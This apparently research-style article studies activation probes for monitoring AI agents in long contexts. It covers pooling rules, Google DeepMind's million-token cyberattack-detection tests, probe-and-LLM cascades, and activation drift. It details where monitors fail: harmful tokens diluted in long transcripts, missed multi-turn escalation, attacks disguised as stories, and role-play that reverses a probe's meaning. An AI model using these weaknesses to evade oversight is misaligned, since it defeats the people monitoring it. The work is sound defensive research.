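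Anthropic has long checked transcripts after the fact and is now moving toward earlier intervention. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring after Claude agents gained access to live computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has also warned that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. In a long session, a real-time monitor must either reread the growing transcript at each check or use only the latest part and any summary of the rest.

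## How a probe turns a million token scores into one decision

An activation probe scores every token, so its pooling rule may have to reduce a million scores to one, whereas a monitor that reads a transcript in chunks has perhaps a hundred to combine. The choice of rule often matters little on short texts, but on very long ones it can determine whether the probe works. In tests at Google, a probe that pooled by attention missed 88% of long harmful prompts. A probe trained in the same way but using maximum pooling missed none of them, but it flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

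### Five pooling rules

Let sⱼ be the probe's score for token j in a text of n tokens, where a higher score means a more suspicious token. *Mean pooling* takes the plain average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose that 200 tokens in a row describe an attack and score +4 each, while every other token scores −1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the scores sum to 800 − 800 = 0, so the mean is 0. In a text of a million tokens, they sum to 800 − 999,800 = −999,000, so the mean is −0.999. A harmless text of either length has a mean of −1. The attack raises the mean by 1 in the short text but by only 0.001 in the long one, an increase that ordinary variation between texts would easily hide.

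*Attention pooling* lets some tokens count for more than others. The probe learns a second set of weights, which gives each token a relevance rⱼ, and takes a weighted average:

score = (e^r₁ × s₁ + … + e^rₙ × sₙ) / (e^r₁ + … + e^rₙ)

This is the softmax again, and it dilutes the signal from harmful tokens just as a language model's attention does. If the harmful tokens have a relevance of 5 and the others 0, the score is 3.87 in the text of 1,000 tokens and −0.86 in the text of a million. A larger gap in relevance between the harmful tokens and the others would preserve the signal, but training only on short texts puts little pressure on a probe to learn one.

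*Maximum pooling* keeps only the highest score:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The attack now scores 4 at both lengths. But an extra token can raise the maximum and never lower it, so longer harmless texts tend to score higher. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 such scores is about 2.2 on average, and the highest of a million is about 3.9. A threshold of 3 would flag about 3% of the short harmless texts and practically all of the long ones.

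Two further rules average over a few neighbouring tokens before they take the maximum. An *exponential moving average* updates a running value E at every token, starting from 0:

Eⱼ = α × sⱼ + (1 − α) × Eⱼ₋₁

The final score is the highest value E reaches. With α = 0.5, the latest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If E is −1 when the attack begins, it rises to 1.5 after one harmful token, 2.75 after two and 3.84 after five. A run of suspicious tokens therefore raises the final score much more than an isolated one.

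*Rolling-window pooling* averages every stretch of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

score = max over t of (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w

With w = 10, the attack still scores 4, while one stray token of +4 among tokens of −1 gives its window an average of only −0.5. In the bell-curve example, the highest window average in a million harmless tokens is about 0.5, far below a threshold of 3. Averaging removes less noise from real scores, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. The maximum over windows still rises with transcript length, but more slowly.

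### When a maximum is the wrong choice

The example favours the maximum because all the harm is in one place. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied a property that is spread over the whole text. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake, such as requests for medical advice. Attention pooling and the mean were among the best rules. The maximum and the 40-token rolling window were generally worse, although they did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues think this is probably because whether much is at stake often depends on every token of the conversation.

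On very short texts, a probe may not need to combine token scores, because the last token's activation can summarize everything before it. For texts of at most 512 tokens, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for a probe that used only the last token, compared with 0.885 for the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for the mean.

Using only the last activation works less well as texts grow. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined a detector that compares a prompt's last activation with those of 50 permitted and 50 forbidden example prompts. Its AUROC for harmful content, averaged over two small models, was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. Using longer example prompts raised the AUROC on the long prompts to 0.722. Ronchetti then took a score at every 256th token and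 averaged the two highest, which raised it to 0.828.

Averaging the top two scores is a compromise between the maximum and the mean, since one stray score counts for only half. But the gain doesn't show that such a rule would find a brief harmful passage, because in Ronchetti's long prompts a separate text-based detector recognised the harmful topic about equally well from the beginning, middle and end. The longest prompt was also only about 6,500 tokens.

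The maximum's advantage over the mean doesn't grow reliably with length either. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes that detect invented facts in a model's answers. On one model, Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. On the smallest of the three models, the lead was about one point at both limits. The mean did better at the higher limit on two of the three models, perhaps because long answers contain more errors. Dilution depends on the share of harmful tokens, which doesn't necessarily shrink as a text gets longer.

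Taking the maximum token score works better for detecting an agent's upload of private files, which may take up a few dozen tokens, than for detecting a transfer split into parts, which might not contain any single token that looks suspicious.

### Google's test at 900,000 tokens

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested all five rules on the same task, recognising requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems make similar requests.

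The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. Each probe read activations from a layer halfway through the model. In every design except the plain linear probes, a small neural network processed each activation before pooling. The attention probes added up the outputs of several heads. Because training starts from random weights, the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

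Each long test prompt combined a short request with whole code repositories from GitHub. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The researchers set the thresholds on validation data that contained only short prompts. Each threshold minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack. They then used the same thresholds on prompts at least 90 times as long as the short attacks.

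One of the designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the best-scoring versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling on its own. Its probe was trained on short prompts, but the search used some long ones to score the candidates, so the result is weaker evidence that a design can handle long prompts when none were used to develop it.

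| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Probe trained with attention, used with a maximum | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Probe trained and used with a maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within a rolling window of 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
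| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The linear probe with mean pooling flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so its alarms carried almost no information about which prompts were attacks. The individual token scores still contained that information. A linear probe trained the same way missed only 1.73% of the attacks when the researchers replaced the mean with a moving average. This comparison is the best evidence that mean pooling itself caused the misses.

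The attention probe failed in the same direction, as expected from dilution. In the paper's table, it raised no false alarms but missed 88% of attacks. The paper's text, however, introduces maximum pooling as a fix for attention probes that raise too many alarms on long inputs. The latest version still contains this discrepancy, but the numbers fit the paper's other argument for maximum pooling, that it prevents dilution.

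The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for their further experiments. It weights the tokens within each window by attention. A harmful token shares the weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is, so dilution can't grow with length. But one token with high relevance can dominate its window, which weakens the protection against stray scores.

These percentages come from modest counts. The rolling-window probe flagged 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks, but it excluded those whose request also appeared in the training data, and the published miss rates are consistent with a total of 231. On that total, the rolling-window probe missed 7 attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, too small a difference to rank them with confidence. The attention probe trained on long prompts was probably tested on a different set, because its two rates don't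 correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231 or 812.

### Thresholds from short prompts

Some of the 43.97% came from the threshold rather than the probe's inability to tell long attacks from long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fifth of the weight on misses, which makes every threshold stricter. The probe trained with attention and used with a maximum then flagged only 3.82% of the long harmless prompts and missed 2.16% of the long attacks.

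But the stricter threshold raised its miss rate on short attacks from 8.35% to 24.13%. This is expected when a score rises with length, because a threshold high enough for a million tokens is too high for a few hundred. A developer with only short validation prompts also can't know how much stricter to make the threshold.

The rolling-window probe was less sensitive to the threshold, but the stricter setting still cut its false alarms on long prompts from 1.23% to 0.37% and raised its misses from 3.03% to 9.96%. Misses for AlphaEvolve's design rose from 4.76% to 30.30%, so its low miss rate in the table depends heavily on the particular threshold used.

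Results for the designs that use a maximum also varied with seemingly minor choices. A probe trained and used with a maximum flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, but a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. Each head adds its own maximum to the total, so the upward drift may add up across heads. Results also varied widely between versions of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights.

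Training on long prompts avoids these difficulties, and it allowed an ordinary attention probe to do as well as any other design. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Long prompts are hard to train on because their activations take up so much memory. If a model used 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations from one layer for a single million-token prompt would take up 8 gigabytes. The full training set didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to build software to load it piece by piece.

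### Conversations over several turns

A probe that works on long inputs may still do badly when harm emerges gradually. Kramár and colleagues also tested synthetic conversations that begin innocently and turn into a request for an attack over several turns. They compared these with conversations about security that never become malicious.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
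|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Probe trained with attention, used with a maximum | 2.70% | 70.49% |
| Attention within a rolling window of 10 tokens | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts as well | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51% | 19.67% |

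No classifier did well on both columns. The two with the fewest misses flagged most of the harmless conversations, so they may have reacted to the topic of security rather than to malicious intent. The rates in the right-hand column are consistent with a total of only 61 conversations, in which case each conversation changes a rate by 1.6 percentage points.

Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on such prompts from 88% to about 1%, but its miss rate on conversations fell only from 36% to 29%. Length and gradual escalation therefore seem largely separate problems, though the training set's 41 multi-turn attacks may have been too few.

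Disguised attacks were even harder to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attack requests as part of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. These misses occurred on short prompts, so good results on long prompts are weak evidence that a monitor can catch an opponent who tries to avoid detection.

### Why a long prompt isn't an agent episode

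All the million-token results are for user prompts padded with code, not for agents at work. Kramár and colleagues monitored only the model's input and didn't test whether a probe could raise an alarm while the model was still working.

In each attack prompt, the probe has to find an explicit request for help with an attack, written by a person and surrounded by unrelated code. When an agent does harm, the probe may instead have to find a command that differs from a legitimate one only in the address it contains. The agent may never describe the command as harmful, and the surrounding work is usually relevant to it.

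The test is also easier than it looks when the request opens the prompt. Later text can't change earlier activations, so the request's activations are the same whether a million tokens of code follow or none, and taking the maximum preserves their score exactly. Requests near the end test whether the probe still recognises harm after a long context, but the paper gives no separate results for the three positions.

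In an agent episode, the company would want the score while the work is under way. All five rules allow this at little cost, because none needs to go back over earlier tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe only has to store, for each head, its current score A and the sum Z of the terms e^r so far. When a new token arrives with relevance r and score s, the update is

new A = A + β × (s − A), where β = e^r / (Z + e^r)

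As Z grows, β shrinks, and each new token changes the score less. If every earlier token has a relevance of 0 and the new one has a relevance of 5, β is 0.13 after 1,000 tokens and 0.00015 after a million, so a harmful action late in a long episode would barely change the score.

The mean has the same weakness. If the 200 harmful tokens in the earlier example come first, the running mean is 4 after token 200 and falls to 0 by token 1,000. A company would see this early peak if it checked the score throughout the episode, but would see only −0.999 if it checked just once, at the end of a million tokens. If the 200 tokens come last, the running mean never rises above −0.999, so checking more often doesn't help. A maximum or a rolling window responds to the harmful tokens the same way wherever they occur, provided that the activations haven't changed.

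### Cascades of a probe and a language model

A probe doesn't have to make every decision alone. In a *cascade*, the probe scores every text, and a more expensive language model reads only those on which the probe is unsure. The design has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the text passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system raises an alarm.
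- If the score lies between them, the language model decides.

If a fraction f of the texts goes to the language model and the texts are of similar length, the cascade costs about f times as much as sending every text to the language model, because the probe's cost is negligible. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives f for the cascade with the lowest error as 8% in one place and 3% in another.

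The gain in accuracy depends on which texts the language model gets. The paper approximates the cascade's error as

(1 − f) × probe's error + f × language model's error

With an overall error of 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, 2.04% for Flash and f = 8%, the formula gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The formula assumes that the texts in the middle are no harder for the probe than any others. But the probe makes many of its mistakes there, so a small f can remove a large part of its errors. The cascade also avoids the language model's mistakes on all the other texts, so it can have a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone.

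The size of this gain is uncertain. The confidence intervals of most cascades in the comparison overlap, and Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The overall errors also need some caution, because they follow from the individual rates only if a miss has a weight of 2, while the paper states a weight of 5. Kramár and colleagues also write that one variant of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but their table gives it an overall error of 2.50%, which is higher than the errors of Flash and Pro.

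McKenzie and colleagues found independent evidence that cascades help on shorter texts. Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the best language model caught 55%. They sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. For a given budget, this beat either method alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

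Their rule for choosing the doubtful cases wouldn't carry over to agent monitoring, however. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly at the boundary between the two groups. If one episode in a thousand is harmful, the median score belongs to an ordinary episode, and the rule would send the language model texts that aren't in doubt.

The cost estimate also changes when prompts differ in length. If there are 990 prompts of 1,000 tokens and 10 of a million tokens, and the language model reads 8% of the prompts, including all 10 long ones, it reads about 10.1 million of the 11 million tokens, or 92%. A probe trained on short texts may well be unsure about long ones more often, so a company should measure f in tokens as well as in prompts.

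### When the probe is confidently wrong

A cascade can correct only the mistakes that the probe is unsure about. Let a be the share of harmful texts above the upper threshold, b the share between the thresholds, and m the language model's recall on those in between. Then

recall of the cascade = a + b × m

so recall can never exceed a + b, however good the language model is. The attention probe in the Gemini study caught 12% of the long attacks at its single threshold. Suppose that a quarter of the attacks it missed scored just below that threshold and went to a language model that caught 94% of them. Recall would rise to only about 33%, because the language model would never receive the rest.

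Dilution produces this kind of error. In the earlier example, mean pooling gives the attack in a million tokens a score of −0.999 and a harmless text −1. If the lower threshold were set low enough to count the attack as doubtful, nearly every harmless text would go to the language model too, and the saving would disappear. Here, a score far from the threshold reflects only the amount of harmless text, so it shouldn't be taken as a sign of confidence.

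Taking the maximum token score tends to cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If a long harmless prompt scores above the upper threshold, the system raises an alarm without running the language model. A company can prevent this by removing the upper threshold, so that the language model checks every alarm. The cost then depends on how many alarms the probe raises. Out of 1,000 long prompts, including 10 attacks, the attention-trained probe used with a maximum would send about 445 to the language model, and the rolling-window probe would send about 22.

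If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second arrangement would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks and raise a false alarm in roughly one in twelve batches of 1,000. That assumption is optimistic for very long texts, because length also makes language models miss more harm.

With a maximum or a rolling window, the probe also gives the position of the highest score. A language model could then read only the user's instructions and a few thousand tokens around that position, which would take far less compute and leave much less text to search. Kramár and colleagues gave the language model the whole prompt, so they didn't test this.

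## How activations change as context accumulates

A pooling rule can hide a harmful action even when the probe scores every token as well as it did in training, but the token scores can also become less accurate. A probe's weights stay fixed after training, while the model computes each activation from everything that came before, so the same command has different activations at steps 5 and 250 of an episode. How much accuracy the probe loses depends on how the activations change.

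### Offset, scale and meaning

The probe computes score = w·x + b, where x is the activation. Suppose first that, deep in a transcript, every activation gains the same extra vector d. This is an *offset*:

w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

The offset d moves every score by w·d. Only the part of d that lies along w affects the scores, so even a large offset can leave them unchanged. With the weights (1, 0.5, 0.8) from the first example of a probe, d = (1, −2, 0) changes no score, since 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while the smaller d = (1, 0, 0) raises every score by 1.

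A change of *scale* multiplies every activation by a number c:

w·(cx) + b = c(w·x) + b

Halving the activation halves w·x but doesn't change the constant b. In the same example, w·x was 1.6 and b was −1, so the score was 0.6. After halving, the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it goes from positive to negative.

The direction w can also change its *meaning*. In the training data, harmful texts lie further along w than harmless ones. If δ is the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, the average gap between their scores is

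w·δ = |w| × |δ| × cos θ

where |w| and |δ| are the sizes of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. If the accumulated context turns δ away from w, the gap shrinks. At 90° it is zero, and beyond 90° harmless texts score higher than harmful ones.

In an invented example, harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0, harmful scores follow one with mean 4, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, b is 0, and the threshold is 2.

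| Change | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | Standard deviation | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Offset of +1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 30.9% | almost 100% | 0.998 |
| Offset of −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 0.998 |
| Scale halved | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 50% | 0.998 |
| Meaning reversed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.002 |

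A new threshold fully corrects for an offset or a change of scale, because both preserve the ranking of the scores, but no threshold can correct for a reversed ranking. The new threshold is 3.5 for the offset of +1.5 and 1 for the halved scale.

However, the ranking of harmful tokens above harmless ones holds only among tokens at the same depth. If harmless tokens late in a transcript have a score offset of +4, they score as high on average as harmful tokens near the start. A rule that compares tokens from different depths, such as taking the maximum score, then can't separate these two groups, even though AUROC is 0.998 at each depth.

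Recall alone doesn't show which change has happened. If δ turns by 60° and the noise stays the same, the harmful mean falls to 2 and recall to 50%, as with the halved scale. But lowering the threshold to 1 then gives 84.1% recall and 15.9% false positives, compared with 97.7% and 2.3% when only the scale has changed. So a developer who finds that a probe misses half the harm in long transcripts also needs the scores of harmless transcripts to decide whether to recalibrate the probe or retrain it.

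### Averages over more tokens

There is a simple reason to expect some change with length. Attention outputs are weighted averages, and an average over many tokens varies less than an average over few. If a head gives equal weight to N unrelated tokens whose values have standard deviation σ, its output has standard deviation

σ / √N

Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 would cut that by a factor of 10.

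Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, looked for this effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. For each length, they ran 100 sequences through the model and measured how much one component of the attention output varied between them. With random tokens and no position information, this variation fell as length increased, roughly as the formula predicts. It also fell clearly with ordinary sentences, even though the words in a sentence are closely related.

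When a one-layer toy model trained on sequences of up to 16 tokens was tested on sequences of up to 16,384, its outputs became less spread out and their mean drifted. Its accuracy at retrieving the largest item fell from 99.6% to 20.8%. Adding *layer normalisation*, a step that resets the mean and spread of the numbers in a vector, made the outputs more stable overall, but the variation in each component still shrank, and accuracy at the greatest length rose only to 22.6%.

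The size of the effect in a toy model this small is weak evidence of its size in a large model, which already normalises its activations at many points (though usually not directly after attention). The activation a probe reads is also a running total to which each layer adds its attention output, so averaging shrinks only part of that total.

That can be worse for the probe than uniform shrinkage. Suppose a command is harmful only because the user ruled it out 300,000 tokens earlier. The model has to retrieve that fact through attention, and dilution may weaken the resulting signal, while the noise from the command's own words stays as large as before. The gap then shrinks relative to the noise, as in the 60° case, and a new threshold won't restore the probe's accuracy.

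Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found broader evidence that activations change with position. A signal is *stationary* if its statistical properties are the same at every position, which is what a developer assumes who trains a probe on early tokens and applies it to late ones. They ran samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, through two language models and compared the activations with an artificial signal made to be stationary. Three results stand out:

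- The activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, rose steadily with position. For the artificial signal it stayed almost constant.
- The correlation between an activation and those a fixed number of tokens earlier depended on the position.
- The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation.

Lubana and colleagues use these results to criticise *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into a small number of concepts and, in their usual form, assume that this number doesn't grow along the text. They didn't test probes that detect harm. But if later activations contain more information about things other than harm, some of it may overlap with w and add noise to the score. In the example above, doubling the variance of both groups' scores would raise false positives from 2.3% to 7.9% and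 lower AUROC from 0.998 to 0.977.

An alternative method splits each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new. Within a story, the predictable part changed slowly and was more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. A probe that read only the new part might be less affected by slow drift, but it might also miss harm that has been going on for a while, since earlier activations would by then predict it. Nobody appears to have tried this on agent transcripts.

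### The size of activations by position

Researchers have measured changes of scale more directly, by computing the size of the activation (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) at each token position. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, did this for seven models and ten kinds of text. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. These are the figures for five of the models, at a layer three quarters of the way through each:

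| Model | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 140.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 15.7% | 149.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 478.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 99.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction training | 89.6% | 126.1% | 8.8% |

The huge variation figures for prompt tokens in the Llama and Qwen models come mostly from the first token, whose activation is far larger than the rest. For example, if the first token's activation has size 50 and the other 99 have size 1, the coefficient of variation is 327%. The variation settles down after the first few tokens. Gemma's activations vary more at most layers, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where that model applies its normalisation.

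For most of the instruction-trained models, the average activation size of generated tokens was nearly constant across positions, which should help a probe that scores what an agent writes. But Aparin and Gaintseva measured a prompt and a single continuation, only 128 tokens long in their main experiments, whereas an agent's own words alternate with long tool outputs.

They also trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on three inputs: the raw activation, the activation divided by its size, and the size alone. Dividing by the size barely reduced accuracy, and probes trained on the size alone were nearly useless. Developers can therefore probably remove changes of scale with little loss of accuracy by dividing every activation by its size before applying the probe, but this doesn't undo an offset or a change of meaning.

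A probe can easily skip the oversized first activation. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that this activation is the same for all texts in models that begin every text with the same marker.

Ruscio and colleagues studied models that encode only the distance between two tokens. They found that the models' attention patterns still contain traces of absolute position, such as whether a token is the 50th or the 100th. These traces were strongest in the first five tokens, fell to about a quarter of that strength over the next several, and were small beyond the 25th.

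Part of the explanation is the softmax denominator. It is a sum with one term for each token so far, so it changes quickly at first and then more slowly. If the terms for distant tokens become negligible, the sum levels off and position stops mattering. Otherwise it keeps growing, and with equal terms it is a thousand times larger at a million tokens than at a thousand. The texts in this analysis were 256 tokens long, too short to show which happens in an agent transcript.

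Newer designs may not have the oversized first activation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a *gate*, which lets an attention head output almost nothing when no token is relevant. The gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation value from about 1,053 to about 94. Measurements on Llama or Qwen2.5 may therefore not apply to a current model with gated attention, such as Kimi K3.

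Giving a probe each token's position as an extra input can fail to correct for drift. *Evaluating Trajectory Features for Routing Final-Layer Attention* (2026) tests a small classifier that has position among its inputs and decides at which tokens to run the attention in a model's last layer. The researchers set its threshold so that it would fire on about 20% of tokens in 512-token stretches. In 4,096-token stretches, it fired on 86.9% of tokens in SmolLM3 and 35.6% in Qwen3.5.

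If the scores followed a bell curve and only their mean moved, the shift would be about 1.9 standard deviations in SmolLM3 and 0.5 in Qwen3.5. The researchers don't attribute the whole drift to the activations, because the position input went up to eight times the range on which they had fitted the classifier. The classifier is unrelated to safety, but the example shows that a threshold can become badly wrong within a few thousand tokens, and that the error can differ greatly between two models.

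### When a direction reverses its meaning

The clearest evidence of a change in meaning comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a January 2026 preprint by researchers at Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B and followed it through several conversations.

They began with yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation at the answer token. They trained a logistic regression, a type of linear probe, on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from false ones, and kept the other 10% for testing.

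Their first probe failed when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few exchanges with deliberately wrong answers followed. The probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones, so it might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true. The researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, which forced the probe to find a direction that worked in both conditions. They used this direction for the main experiments.

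They summarise its performance with a *margin score*. For each question qᵢ, let φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) be the probe's score for the factual answer and φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) its score for the false one. Then

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where Σ means the sum over all questions. This measure suits the problem well, because an offset cancels in the subtraction, and a change of scale makes the margin larger or smaller but can't change its sign. If the two answers to a question score 3 and −3, the margin is 6. It is still 6 if both scores drop by 2, and it is 3 if both are halved. A negative margin means that the direction's meaning has reversed.

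The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, published in earlier research, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points in each conversation, the researchers asked Gemma questions about its topic and generic questions about science. The margin stayed roughly the same for the generic questions but became negative for questions on the topic in both conversations.

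The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The chakra questions are the cleaner test because the correct answers to questions about consciousness are open to dispute. In addition to the reversal, the consciousness conversation moved the scores of all answers somewhat toward the false side.

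Several further experiments suggest that the cause was the role the model was playing, not the amount of text. In a scripted argument, two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the turns alternated. The context grew throughout, so length can't explain these reversals. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back.

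Fiction had much less effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one, the margin hardly changed if the story was about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more if it was about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models adapt more strongly to a conversation in which they have apparently taken a position than to a story presented as fiction.

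The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and hardly present in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be stronger in larger models. It also appeared with a method that, unlike logistic regression, finds directions without labelled answers. After a conversation, this method often did worse than chance on the topic questions, and sometimes on the generic ones too.

Something similar could plausibly happen to an agent. Suppose it spends two hundred steps testing a company's defences at the user's request, and by the end treats switching off safeguards as part of the job. If the model then represents a harmful command the way it represents a legitimate one, a probe for wrongdoing might give the command a low score. The stable results for generic questions suggest that harm unrelated to the work would be easier to detect.

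This analogy has weak points, though. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, chosen because they were likely to change the model's answers. Their main probe was for factuality, and they read it at the answer to a question they had inserted. Inserting the question may have affected the activations. They trained the probe on isolated questions and the opposite-day prompt, so one trained on many long conversations might be steadier. None of the experiments involved an agent using tools.

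### Evidence beyond 100,000 tokens

Almost no direct measurements of activations exist at the length of a long agent episode. According to Rizwan and colleagues, published figures on first-token attention and the largest activations stop at 128,000 tokens, and the report on Kimi K3, which accepts a million tokens, gives only benchmark scores. They also cite a study of a 4-million-token stream, but its method keeps only the first few tokens and a recent window in memory. Their own experiments used models with about a million parameters, which are far too small to provide the missing measurements.

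The million-token prompts that Kramár and colleagues used provide fairly encouraging, though indirect, evidence about drift. Their linear probe with a moving average missed 1.73% of the long attacks. Only attacks with the request late in the prompt can reveal drift. If these made up about two thirds of the total, the probe caught at least 97% of them, even if they included every miss. The direction it had learned must therefore have kept most of its meaning after a great deal of unrelated code.

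It also flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. An offset could have caused this, but so could the fact that longer prompts have more chances to produce a high score. The published rates don't separate the two effects.

Unrelated code is a mild test, however, because it gives the model no role to play. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark of how a model's persona changes during long coding sessions. Late in a session, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions about itself, such as what its favourite programming language was. Another model scored the answers, giving lower scores for greater departures from Claude's usual persona. The answers departed further from that persona after a real coding session, with an average score of 0.92, than after filler of the same length, with an average of 2.10. The researchers measured only behaviour, so it is unknown whether any direction in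 the activations changed too.

Reversal has therefore been established in conversations but not tested in very long agent episodes. A researcher with access to a model's activations could test for it directly by taking a harmful command and a harmless counterpart, inserting each into real agent transcripts after 1,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and comparing the probe's scores. If the average scores for the two commands shifted by the same amount, the cause would be an offset. If the gap between the averages and the spread of scores around them shrank in proportion, the cause would be a change of scale. If the gap shrank while the spread stayed the same, the probe's direction would have lost its meaning, and if the gap changed sign, that meaning would have reversed.

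Saved transcripts would probably be good enough for studying how activations change as context accumulates. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, the margin reversed much as it had when they replayed replies written by another model.

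## What probes trained on short prompts detect in agent trajectories

A probe can fail on an agent's transcript even if the transcript is no longer than its training texts. The probe is trained to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, and it can use any consistent difference between the two groups. If all the harmful examples mention passwords and none of the harmless ones do, a probe that detects mentions of passwords classifies every training example correctly.

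Such a cue can fail on prompts from a different dataset. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would give a harmful answer. On Gemma-4-12B, their probes had an AUROC of up to 0.96 on test prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. But a probe trained on WildGuardMix had an AUROC of only 0.31 on a second dataset, Aegis, so it ranked harmless cases above harmful ones more often than not.

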